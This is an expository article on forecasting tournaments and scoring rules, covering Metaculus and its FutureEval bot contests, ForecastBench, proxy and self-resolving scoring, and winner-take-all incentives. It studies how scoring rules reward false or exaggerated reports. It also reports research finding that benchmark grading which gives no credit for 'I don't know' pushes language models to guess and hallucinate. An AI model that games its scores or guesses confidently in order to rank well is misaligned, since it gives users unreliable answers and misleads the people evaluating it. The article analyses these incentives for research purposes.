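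Metaculus withholds prizes below $50 in tournaments that end after 1 June 2025 and gives the money to players with higher scores. This creates a second threshold at which a gamble can pay, because a player just below it would get no prize anyway and so loses no money if the gamble fails.

### Choosing which questions to answer

Multiplying a question's proper score by a weight keeps it proper if the weight does not depend on the outcome or the reports. Metaculus typically changes a question's weight when the question is closely correlated with others in the tournament. Lowering the weights of such questions also limits the problem with squared prizes. Ten nearly identical questions at full weight would act as one question worth ten times the points, so a player with 1,000 points would have as much incentive to misreport on them as a player with 100 points has on a single question.

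An unanswered question earns 0 Peer points, which is what the average player earns. A player that knows nothing about the topic can do at least as well by reporting the average of its rivals' probabilities. Its Peer score then cannot be negative, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. In the example above, B's rivals average 55%. If B reported 55%, it would earn 11.6 points if the answer is yes and 18.5 if it is no.

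Average scores create the opposite incentive, which is to skip questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove this for the quadratic score in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. A player that reports the true probability expects to score 0.84 when that probability is 20% or 80%, but only 0.79 when it is 30%. To protect an average of 0.84, a player should therefore skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%. If it reports anything between 40% and 60%, its average falls whatever the outcome.

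If the organiser subtracts the crowd's score but still takes an average, a player protects its average by skipping any question on which it expects a smaller lead over the crowd than its average lead so far. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5% and a player is certain that it won't happen. Reporting 0% would correct the crowd but gain the player only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen put the usual lead of good forecasters at 0.05 or more, so a player with that average would lower it by sharing what it knows.

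Adding up the relative scores removes this problem because even small gains count. But it also gives players a reason to copy the crowd on questions they have not studied, as B could. Sempere and Lawsen warn that this copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to react to news, because people who copy seldom return to update their forecasts.

### The 2021 audit and the rules now

Sempere and Lawsen examined the rules of three platforms: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. They found that the last two, which averaged the Brier score over the time a question stayed open, could reward misreporting. If an event had a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and no chance for the rest of the year, forecasters had a reason to report 74% at the start. An early "yes" ended the question, so the opening report counted in full, but if the answer was "no", it counted for only 2 weeks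 out of 52. With those weights, the formula for an outcome-dependent multiplier gives 74%. Subtracting the crowd's score, as Good Judgment Open may have done, doesn't change this incentive because the forecaster cannot affect the crowd's score.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and that its professional Superforecasters used a separate platform with a proper scoring rule. The public site still mattered because Good Judgment recruited Superforecasters from the top 2% of its users. The finding applies to the two platforms' rules as of 2021. Metaculus already avoided the error by scoring the days after an early resolution as 0.

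Metaculus has since replaced most of the other rules in the audit. In 2021 its main leaderboard used a points system in which forecasters generally lost points only when they were both wrong and confident. One of the audit's two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community median. Metaculus stopped using those points as its main score in late 2023 and introduced its current tournament rule in March 2024.

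Copying the community forecast can still earn Peer points, because it is better than most of the individual forecasts that make it up. To limit this, Metaculus hides the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions. Its tournaments for AI systems use a "spot" score, which normally counts only the forecast standing when the community forecast is revealed.

The audit's complaint about secrecy still applies, because sharing information can lower a player's Peer score. In the three-player example, suppose A posts a comment that persuades C to move from 30% to 60%, and the answer is yes. A's Peer score drops from 63.4 to 28.8, although A's forecast hasn't changed. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered. A player can also raise its relative score by opening a second account and using it to make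 terrible forecasts. If C stayed at 30% and A's second account forecast 1%, A's Peer score would rise from 63.4 to 188.4.

Sempere and Lawsen also simulated prizes for the top three places. In a tournament of five questions with 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported them honestly and 17.3% when it distorted two of its answers. Metaculus's squared rule reduces this problem because second place pays almost as much as first when the totals are close.

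### FutureEval and its bot tournaments

FutureEval is Metaculus's programme for testing AI forecasters on events that have not happened yet. It launched under that name in February 2026 and has three parts: a leaderboard of major models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments for bots with $175,000 in prizes a year, and human forecasts for comparison (Metaculus, 2026). A bot here is an AI system that a developer built to research questions and submit forecasts automatically.

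The main tournament runs three times a year, with a prize pool of $50,000 and 300 to 500 questions. Bots can join at any time and start with 0 points, which puts them in the middle of the leaderboard. Developers who want faster feedback can enter MiniBench, a series of two-week contests, each with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Software writes and resolves the MiniBench questions.

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and Metaculus ranked them by total points. GreeneiBot2 won with 5,442 points from 288 questions. Two other bots had average scores that would have put them in the top five, but they ranked lower because they answered fewer questions: futuresearch answered 51 and finished 41st, and winstonBot answered 137 and finished 21st. Metaculus explains that such averages may reflect luck, and that ranking by total encourages bots to answer more questions, which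 reduces the uncertainty.

Even the top places are uncertain. GreeneiBot2's average of 18.9 points has a 95% confidence interval of 15.2 to 22.6, while the tenth-placed bot's interval is 9.2 to 18.6. Under the squared prize rule, GreeneiBot2's total would earn a prize 2.1 times as large as the tenth-placed bot's.

Metaculus also compares bots with ten of its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their track records. It combines the top ten bots' forecasts into one team forecast, does the same for the Pros, and scores the teams head to head. A negative score means the Pros won.

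| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time, but this does not prove that they are equal. The spring interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 shared questions. With the same spread of scores, Metaculus would need about 830 questions to distinguish a true gap of 1.25 points from zero.

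The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions but finished almost level with them, because many of the bots' wins were larger. Individual results favoured the Pros more clearly, as they took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. The team result also depends on which bots are included. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

A bot's rank measures its whole system, including how it searches and combines forecasts. Metaculus runs its own simple bots with one standard prompt. In spring 2026, for the first time in the series, none of them reached the top ten. Many bots also cap extreme probabilities, which suits a log-based score. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that capping was the feature most strongly correlated with performance among winners of the autumn 2025 tournament (r = 0.48), though this does not show that caps caused the better scores.

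### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the site's most popular tournament for people, but bots may also enter. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, who spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat the entries of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

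The Cup scores forecasts over time, so a player gains by being right early and staying right. Its $5,000 in prizes went to human entrants because Metaculus does not let bots win money there. The squared rule therefore gave the bots' developers no direct incentive to take risks. However, a startup that wants publicity may care mainly about coming first, which creates a different incentive.

The win shows that an AI system can outscore several hundred entrants on questions that resolve within about four months. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The newsletter Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches; its author works with Preseen, one of the competing startups. Luck also helps decide who wins a single tournament when many strong entrants have similar scores.

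### ForecastBench and its difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench compares AI systems that may have answered different questions at different times. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it as a continuing benchmark without prizes. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates 250 "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other 250 are "market" questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities.

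A plain average would favour systems that happened to get easy questions. On market questions, ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard therefore takes the system's quadratic score and subtracts the quadratic score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If a system reports 70%, the market price is 60% and the answer is yes, the system scores 0.91 − 0.84 = 0.07. The rule stays proper as long as the system does not move the price by trading in the market. ForecastBench then averages the results. To discourage skipping, it requires answers to 95% of the questions and treats missing answers as reports of 50%.

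The adjustment does not remove every difference in difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that the average forecaster did better relative to the market when the price was near 50%. A system with more of these questions would have an advantage. Dominus estimates the effect is only 0.0006 on the quadratic scale for the comparison between AI systems and people.

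ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √L), where L is the average squared error. Always reporting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. For adjusted market scores, L is the market's average error minus the amount by which the forecaster beat the market. The conversion doesn't change the entrants' order on any given day, but the published values can change over time. The superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because newer questions raised the market's average error.

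In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy with the superforecasters, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead, because the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

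Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts were two years old and that the forecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable as the human forecasts age. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

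A second objection was that the systems might be copying market prices. ForecastBench's question files include the price from ten days before the due date. Dominus calculates that a system submitting this price unchanged would have had an index of about 70.9 in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. So copying that price alone cannot explain either result, though Cassi's system might have looked up newer prices.

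Most entrants did worse than the market. Of 527 with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly below the price on the due date, and none scored significantly above it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The adjustment uses this due-date price, which is newer and more accurate than the price entrants were shown, although Dominus describes the result as losing to the price they were shown. Tested on their own, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the due-date price by 0.022 and 0.017 on the quadratic scale, though the superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 questions.

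### What the rankings leave open

Under a proper scoring rule, a high rank is evidence that a forecaster's predictions were accurate on the questions asked, but it doesn't show how the forecaster achieved that accuracy. In ForecastBench's tests, the institute's standard models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions when they were not given the market price and 68.1 when they were. The second figure mostly reflects the contribution of the price, and simply copying the price would have scored higher.

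A rank on short-term questions also does not necessarily carry over to other kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author interviewed researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists several kinds that remain largely untested. One is the conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The institute tested these about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

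Causal questions are harder to score because nobody observes what would have happened under the other policy. The institute's researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv to get around this. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the outcomes of both choices.

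## When can points be withheld without rewarding false reports?

An organiser may withhold points for some predictions, perhaps because checking every answer costs too much or because negative scores drive players away. A player that maximises its expected points will still report honestly if the decision to withhold them depends on neither its report nor the outcome.

To prove this, suppose the organiser pays the score S(q, x) with probability w and nothing otherwise. If w is the same for every report and for both outcomes, a player with belief p expects

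w · [p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)].

If the organiser scores each prediction with a probability w that does not depend on the report, the expected score is the ordinary expected score times w. The best report therefore stays the same as long as w is greater than zero. The organiser can also give a fixed number of points for each prediction it does not score, since no report can change that number or the chance of receiving it.

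If the organiser is more likely to count a score after one outcome than after the other, the probabilities of counting it act like the outcome-dependent multiplier in the previous section. For example, if the organiser always counts the score when the answer is yes but only half the time when it is no, a player who believes yes is 80% likely has a reason to report 89%. Deciding whether to count a score based on the report also encourages false reports. If the organiser counts only reports of at most 10% or at least 90%, the same player gets no points for reporting 80% but expects about 21 Baseline points for reporting 90%.

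The decision to withhold points can depend on things other than the prediction, such as the topic or a coin toss. The proof therefore also covers an organiser who picks some predictions at random, leaves them unread and awards points only for those. This can help when a prediction might affect its own outcome. Temporarily keeping scores secret to protect the test data does not change the points awarded.

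### Scoring a random sample

To reduce the work of checking answers, the organiser can score only a random fraction f of the predictions and divide each of those scores by f to keep the average the same. A prediction that would have scored S then receives S/f with probability f, which averages S.

Withholding points adds noise. The variance of the points awarded on one question is the average of S² divided by f, minus the square of the average of S. The table shows a player that believes 80%, reports 80% and earns Baseline points.

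| Share of predictions scored | Points if right | Points if wrong | Expected points | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +68 | −132 | 27.8 | 80 |
| 50% | +136 | −264 | 27.8 | 117 |
| 10% | +678 | −1,322 | 27.8 | 266 |
| 1% | +6,781 | −13,219 | 27.8 | 846 |

If the organiser scores one prediction in ten at random, it needs about 11 times as many questions to measure this player's average as precisely as it would by scoring every prediction. It then has to check about 10% more answers, so random scoring doesn't reduce checking if the organiser wants the same precision.

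The zero point also affects the variance here, although it makes no difference when the organiser scores every question. This player's quadratic score is 0.96 or 0.36. Awarding ten times that score on a randomly drawn tenth of the questions multiplies the variance by 120, mostly because the player averages about 8 on a question that is drawn and gets 0 on one that is not. If the organiser first subtracts 0.75, the score for a report of 50%, the variance grows only 11-fold.

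Players must not know which questions the organiser will score, because they would have no reason to be honest or careful on the others. Scaling up the payments on scored questions also preserves the incentive to do research. In the earlier example, a $5 search was worthwhile only if the organiser paid more than $500 per unit of score. An organiser that scores a tenth of the predictions would have to pay more than $5,000 per unit on those to make the same search worthwhile.

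Random scoring does not reward false reports if the player maximises expected points. If the prize grew with the square of the points, the larger swings in points would give players a stronger reason to exaggerate.

### Cancelling negative scores

Suppose the organiser replaces every negative score with zero, so that nobody loses points on a question. Whether a score counts then depends on both the report and the outcome. The first three numbers in each row below come from Metaculus, for a player that believes the event has an 80% chance. The last column shows the effect of replacing negative scores with zero.

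| Report | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score | Expected score with negatives cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 | 54 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +21 | 68 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 | 79 |

A wrong answer loses no points, so the player wants the largest score for a right one. Its best report is 99.9%, the highest Metaculus accepts. A player that is 51% confident would also do best to report 99.9%, so the organiser learns which side each player favours but not how strongly.

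A lower floor makes honest reporting the best strategy for some players. With a floor of −100, almost every player still does best by reporting 0.1% or 99.9%. With a floor of −260, players exaggerate only if their belief is above 80% or below 20%.

An organiser who wants to avoid negative scores can add a constant instead. Adding 897 points to every answer would make all Baseline scores non-negative without changing anyone's best report. But a player who knows nothing could then collect 897 points per question by reporting 50%.

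### Questions that resolve early

Some questions can resolve early in only one direction. Metaculus's example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The question would resolve "yes" as soon as a landing happened, but it can't resolve "no" until 2030. If a platform leaves the days after an early "yes" out of a player's average, the opening forecasts get extra weight, as on the two platforms that Sempere and Lawsen criticised.

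In this example, a question is open for two weeks. The event has a 20% chance of happening in the first week and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance in the second, so the overall chance of "yes" is 36%. A player reports at the start of each week, and the table shows how much the first report counts.

| What happens | Probability | Weight if the organiser drops the remaining week | Weight with score truncation |
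|---|---|---|---|
| Event in week 1 | 20% | 1 | ½ |
| Event in week 2 | 16% | ½ | ½ |
| No event | 64% | ½ | ½ |

If the organiser drops the remaining week, the "yes" cases total 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 and the "no" case is 0.32. The best first report is then 0.28/(0.28 + 0.32), or about 47%, instead of 36%.

The distortion grows with the length of the question. Suppose the question lasts 52 weeks and the event has a 20% chance of happening during the year, with the same risk in each week. The best report for the first week is 55%. This figure is the same for every strictly proper rule, because the weights distort the player's belief before the rule applies to it.

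Metaculus fixes this with score truncation, which keeps the remaining days in the average and gives them a score of 0. The first report then has a weight of one half whatever happens, so 36% is again the best report. The zeros appear only after an early "yes", but this is harmless because nobody can report on a question after it resolves. Metaculus compares each day to a separate question whose weight the organiser must set in advance.

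Metaculus has to explain to its users why truncation lowers the score of a player who is right early. On a two-week question, a player who reports 90% in the first week and sees the event happen that week gets 42 points instead of 85, because the second week counts as 0.

### Points for beating a threshold

Suppose a player gets one point if its score beats the crowd's score and nothing otherwise. The crowd reports 60%, and the player believes 58%. An honest report beats the crowd only if the answer is no, which the player thinks has a 42% chance. Any report above 60% beats the crowd if the answer is yes, which the player thinks has a 58% chance. The player therefore does best to report a number above 60%, even though it believes 60% is already too high, and it has the same chance of earning the point whether it reports 61% or 99%.

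A threshold on the total score can lead the same player to overstate or understate its confidence. Suppose one question remains, the player believes there is an 80% chance that the answer is yes, and the scores are Baseline points. If the player has 2,000 points and needs 2,090, an honest report can add only 68, which is too few. A report of 95% adds 93 points if the answer is yes, giving the player an 80% chance of reaching the threshold. If the player has 2,030 points and needs 2,000, an honest report carries a 20% risk of falling short. A report of 59% loses at most 29 points, so the player is certain to meet the threshold.

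Players near a pass mark give reports that depend more on how close they are to it than on what they believe about the question. Organisers can avoid this by letting points rise with the score across its whole range, without jumps.

### Paying for silence

Many tests ask for an answer instead of a probability and allow the player to say "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and an error costs L points. A player that thinks its best answer has a probability c of being right expects c − (1 − c)L. This is positive only if

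c > L/(1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the organiser sets L = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence needed, t | Penalty for an error | Expected points at 60% confidence | Expected points at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Withholding points from a silent player does not reward false reports, because a player whose confidence is below t reports it honestly by staying silent. The organiser can instead award t points for silence and none for an error. Subtracting t from those scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores of the scheme with penalties, so the incentives are identical.

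With a single threshold t, the organiser learns only whether the player's confidence is above or below t, and would learn more from many thresholds. If the organiser draws t at random between 0 and 1 and the player states its confidence in advance, the average payment is half the sum of a correctness score (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and the quadratic score of the stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models with a reward that combines the same two scores.

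### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

When a wrong answer loses no points, guessing is worthwhile at any confidence above zero. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both an error and "I don't know". If the list of possible answers is finite and includes the right one, at least one answer has a positive chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. A random guess at a birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 tries. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive to guess is one reason language models hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods with confidence.

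Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that a model should never abstain if it gets no credit for doing so.

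The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for errors in each question. A model that doesn't know the penalty can't work out when to leave a question unanswered, and either a cautious model or a bold one could score best, depending on what the penalty is. Some school and university entrance exams already announce a penalty for errors, and earlier versions of the American SAT had one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the remedy on four leading models of late 2025. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and a simple method for reducing errors in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and says it doesn't know if they disagree. The first two columns of results below are for questions that mention no scoring rule, and the last two are for questions that state rewards equivalent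 to a penalty of 1 for each error.

| Model | Share right, one answer | Share right, with the check | Score with stated penalty, one answer | Score with stated penalty, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer that chose methods by accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it cut Gemini's share of wrong answers from 28% to 9%. With a stated penalty, the check raised every model's score. The models also abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

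The experiment shows which method a leaderboard would favour, but not how much developers' attention to leaderboards contributes to hallucination in practice. *Beyond Binary Rewards* provides more direct evidence about causes, reporting that training with right-or-wrong rewards often makes calibration worse.

Researchers also disagree about how many hallucinations better grading could prevent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, which bad grading then amplifies. OpenAI's claim is true in the narrow sense that a model that always abstains makes no errors. But a useful model has to answer some questions, and it can avoid errors on those only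 if its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely attach a confidence threshold to a real question. A model could learn to follow stated penalties in tests and still guess when a user states none. Their three categories also do not cover answers such as "probably in autumn", which may help a user more than no answer or a precise date.

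### Scoring against a stand-in for the outcome

Checking a random sample works when answers are expensive to obtain. It does not help when the answer will not arrive for ten years, or when nobody will ever observe it, such as the effect of a policy that a government did not adopt. The organiser then needs something else to score against.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome with a proxy, which is another estimate of the probability. The quadratic version pays 1 − (q − z)², where z is the proxy. If the player expects the proxy to average m with a variance of v, its expected score is

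1 − (q − m)² − v.

The best report is m, so the rule is strictly proper only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average. Noise in the proxy doesn't change the best report, because the report doesn't affect v. But a player that believes 95% and expects the proxy to average 80% gets its best expected score by reporting 80%. An organiser that builds its proxy from the crowd's forecasts discourages players from reporting what the crowd has missed.

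Witkowski and colleagues tested a proxy for real outcomes on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting programme for the US intelligence services. The proxy was the average forecast on each question, pushed away from 50% so that 70% became 84%. They checked how often proxy scores on 30 questions identified which of two forecasters scored better against real outcomes on another 30. After correcting for luck in the second set, they estimated that the proxy identified the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes, presumably because its scores were less noisy.

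These results concern the measurement of skill, and the experiment did not test how people behave when the proxy determines their points. If every player reports 100% on everything, the proxy also becomes 100% and everyone gets full marks. No player can gain by being the only one to report something else. Witkowski and colleagues warn about these stable patterns of false reports and say the evidence is mixed on whether they arise in practice.

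### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a better-informed player as the stand-in. Their market works as follows:

1. Players arrive one at a time, and each has a private clue and can see all earlier reports.
2. Each player reports a probability once. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
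3. The last few players receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns points for improving on the previous report, with the final report in place of the outcome.

If the previous report was r, the player reports q and the final report is z, the player earns

z · ln(q/r) + (1 − z) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

For example, a player that moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.25 if the final report is 90% and loses 0.26 if it is 30%. A player that repeats the previous report earns nothing.

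An early player could gain by exaggerating if the final player, who sees the earlier reports, believes them and goes along with them. This is because agreement on an extreme probability scores higher than agreement on a moderate one. Before subtracting the previous player's score, two players who agree on 95% score −0.20, while two who agree on 70% score −0.61.

Paying the last few players a flat fee means that only players far enough before the final report are scored against it. An earlier player's false report has little effect on the final player's belief if the final player has seen enough evidence that the earlier player lacked. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how much is enough. If each clue points the right way 70% of the time, the final player needs six clues, including its own, that the earlier player did not have. An organiser that wants an average of 26 players would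 then end the market with probability 1/26 after each report and pay a flat fee to the last six. Each player has about a 21% chance of receiving the fee, whatever it reports, so withholding its score does not reward a false report.

Honesty is the best strategy for each player if all the others are honest, provided that the players maximise expected points, reason perfectly, start from the same prior belief and know all this about one another. Different clues must also lead to different beliefs, and every clue must carry a minimum amount of information without being too revealing. Finally, the clues must be independent given the outcome. Language models trained on much the same text would probably violate this last condition, since they tend to share their mistakes.

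The market has other stable patterns. Players could all repeat the same number, though they would then earn nothing, or they could all swap "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider both less plausible than honesty and leave experiments on their design to future work.

Some evidence comes from simpler self-resolving markets, which *Self-resolving information markets* compared with otherwise identical markets that paid on real outcomes. Their average accuracy was "practically equivalent". The paper's explanation is that traders followed a convention of taking the question at face value and betting on what they believed.

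*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, is sceptical. It compares a self-resolving market to a bubble, because nothing outside the market fixes the value of a bet. It also rejects a market on whether scientific findings would replicate as evidence for the idea. That market's forecasts were right for 75% of the results, and its organisers paid out on the final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected payment on the real results, so they had the usual reason to be honest.

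The laboratory result shows that people can follow the convention, but the theory does not guarantee that they will. The convention is probably weaker among AI systems trained to maximise points, since training would favour any other pattern that earned more points. If an organiser can verify even a few answers, it is safer to award points only on a random sample of real outcomes and accept the noise.

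## What happens when only the top forecaster wins?

Kaggle and many forecasting tournaments add up each player's proper scores and give the prize to the player with the highest total. This format does not preserve the scoring rule's incentive to report honestly. Honest reports maximize a player's expected score, but they may not give the best chance of beating everyone else.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob reports 90% and Charlie reports 10%. Bob scores highest if the event happens and Charlie does if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win even though she reported the true probability. She could raise her chance of winning from zero to one half by reporting 0% or 100% instead.

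Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. Suppose three players know that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest report wins. If all three report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. A player that moves to 0.49 wins whenever the number is below 0.495, which is almost half the time.

### A bonus for beating a rival

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two players who forecast a single event. Each player cares about its proper score and a bonus for beating the other, and a parameter sets the relative weight of the two. In this model, a competitive player should typically exaggerate by reporting a probability further from 50% than the one it believes.

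A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose the rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, whatever the outcome. If the event happens, the player wins when its report q is above the rival's, which has probability q. If the event doesn't happen, the player wins when q is below the rival's report, which has probability 1 − q. A player with belief p therefore wins with probability

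pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This is the expected value of the linear score, the improper rule from the die example. A player that cares only about winning should report 0% or 100%, unless its belief is exactly 50%.

Now let the player give a weight w to winning and 1 − w to its quadratic score. Its best report is

q = p + w(2p − 1) / (2(1 − w)),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. For a belief of 80%, the best report is 83% when winning has a weight of 10%, 90% when the weight is 25%, and 100% when it is 40%.

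Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how someone who uses the forecasts can correct for the exaggeration. In the simple version, a reader who knows that w is 25% can work back from a report of 90% to a belief of 80%. But every belief of 87.5% or more leads to a report of 100%, so a reader who sees 100% can't tell which of those beliefs the forecaster held.

### How often does the best forecaster win?

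The simple contest can pick the wrong winner even if everyone is honest. In simulations of large tournaments in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019), the winner was not likely to be one of the most accurate forecasters when the field included very accurate ones. Even without such forecasters, the winner was less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the few best. This happens even though a more accurate forecaster will probably beat a less accurate one when the two compete alone.

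His standard tournament has 100 questions with true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, ten of each. Suppose one player knows all the true probabilities and reports them. On each question, every rival reports a probability that is five percentage points too high or too low, at random. These errors worsen a rival's total quadratic score by 0.25 points on average, while luck moves the gap between that rival and the informed player by about 0.41 points in a typical tournament.

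The perfect forecaster beats a single rival about 73% of the time. Against ten such rivals, it finishes first only about 4% of the time, less than half the 9% it would get if the organiser picked the winner at random. Against 30 rivals, its chance is below one in 10,000.

This happens because the rivals make different errors. The perfect forecaster has no errors, so its score is fixed once the outcomes are known, but each rival has a separate chance that its errors happened to move its forecasts toward those outcomes. The perfect forecaster would need about 1,400 questions of this kind to have a 90% chance of beating all ten rivals.

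### The winner who modelled his competitors

Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's March Machine Learning Mania in 2017. Entrants in this contest submit a probability for every possible pairing of teams in a US college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues quote a Kaggle interview in which Landgraf said he built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit, and then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five.

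Landgraf followed the contest's incentives. Witkowski and colleagues point out that when players do this, the organiser receives forecasts that are not the players' best estimates, and the players put effort into predicting their rivals instead of the events.

### Risk for players behind, caution for players ahead

Exaggerating is not always the best way to win. Suppose a player's final lead over its strongest rival follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The player wins if the lead is positive, which has probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Honest reports give the highest μ, but a player can also change σ, which may have a larger effect on the chance of winning.

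In the table, honest reports have a σ of 1. The riskier reports raise σ to 1.2 and the safer ones lower it to 0.8, and both reduce μ by 0.1.

| Expected lead if honest | Chance of winning if honest | With riskier reports | With safer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 behind | 6.7% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Level | 50% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| 1.5 ahead | 93.3% | 87.8% | 96.0% |

Taking risks helps a player that expects to lose, while caution helps one that expects to win. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) compares this to basketball, where a team that is behind near the end tries more three-point shots and a team that is ahead runs down the clock. In the cautious strategy, which the paper calls hedging, a player moves its reports towards those of its rivals so that few outcomes can separate their scores.

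### An equilibrium with one event

Monroe and colleagues worked out exactly how two players should forecast a single event when one player knows more than the other. The event's true probability is equally likely to be p or 1 − p. Only the informed player knows which, so the uninformed player believes the event has a 50% chance. Both players know this setup and care only about winning, and the organiser breaks ties at random.

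Suppose the true probability is 80%. If both players are honest, the informed one wins whenever the event happens.

| Informed player reports | Uninformed player reports | Informed player wins | Uninformed player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% or 100%, by coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% or 100%, by coin toss | 65% | 35% |

The uninformed player raises its chance of winning from 20% to 50% by tossing a coin to choose between reporting 0% and 100%. The informed player can then recover part of its advantage by reporting 100%, because the two tie whenever the coin selects 100%. The last row is an equilibrium: neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. An organiser who wanted to know the probability of the event receives only reports of 0% or 100%.

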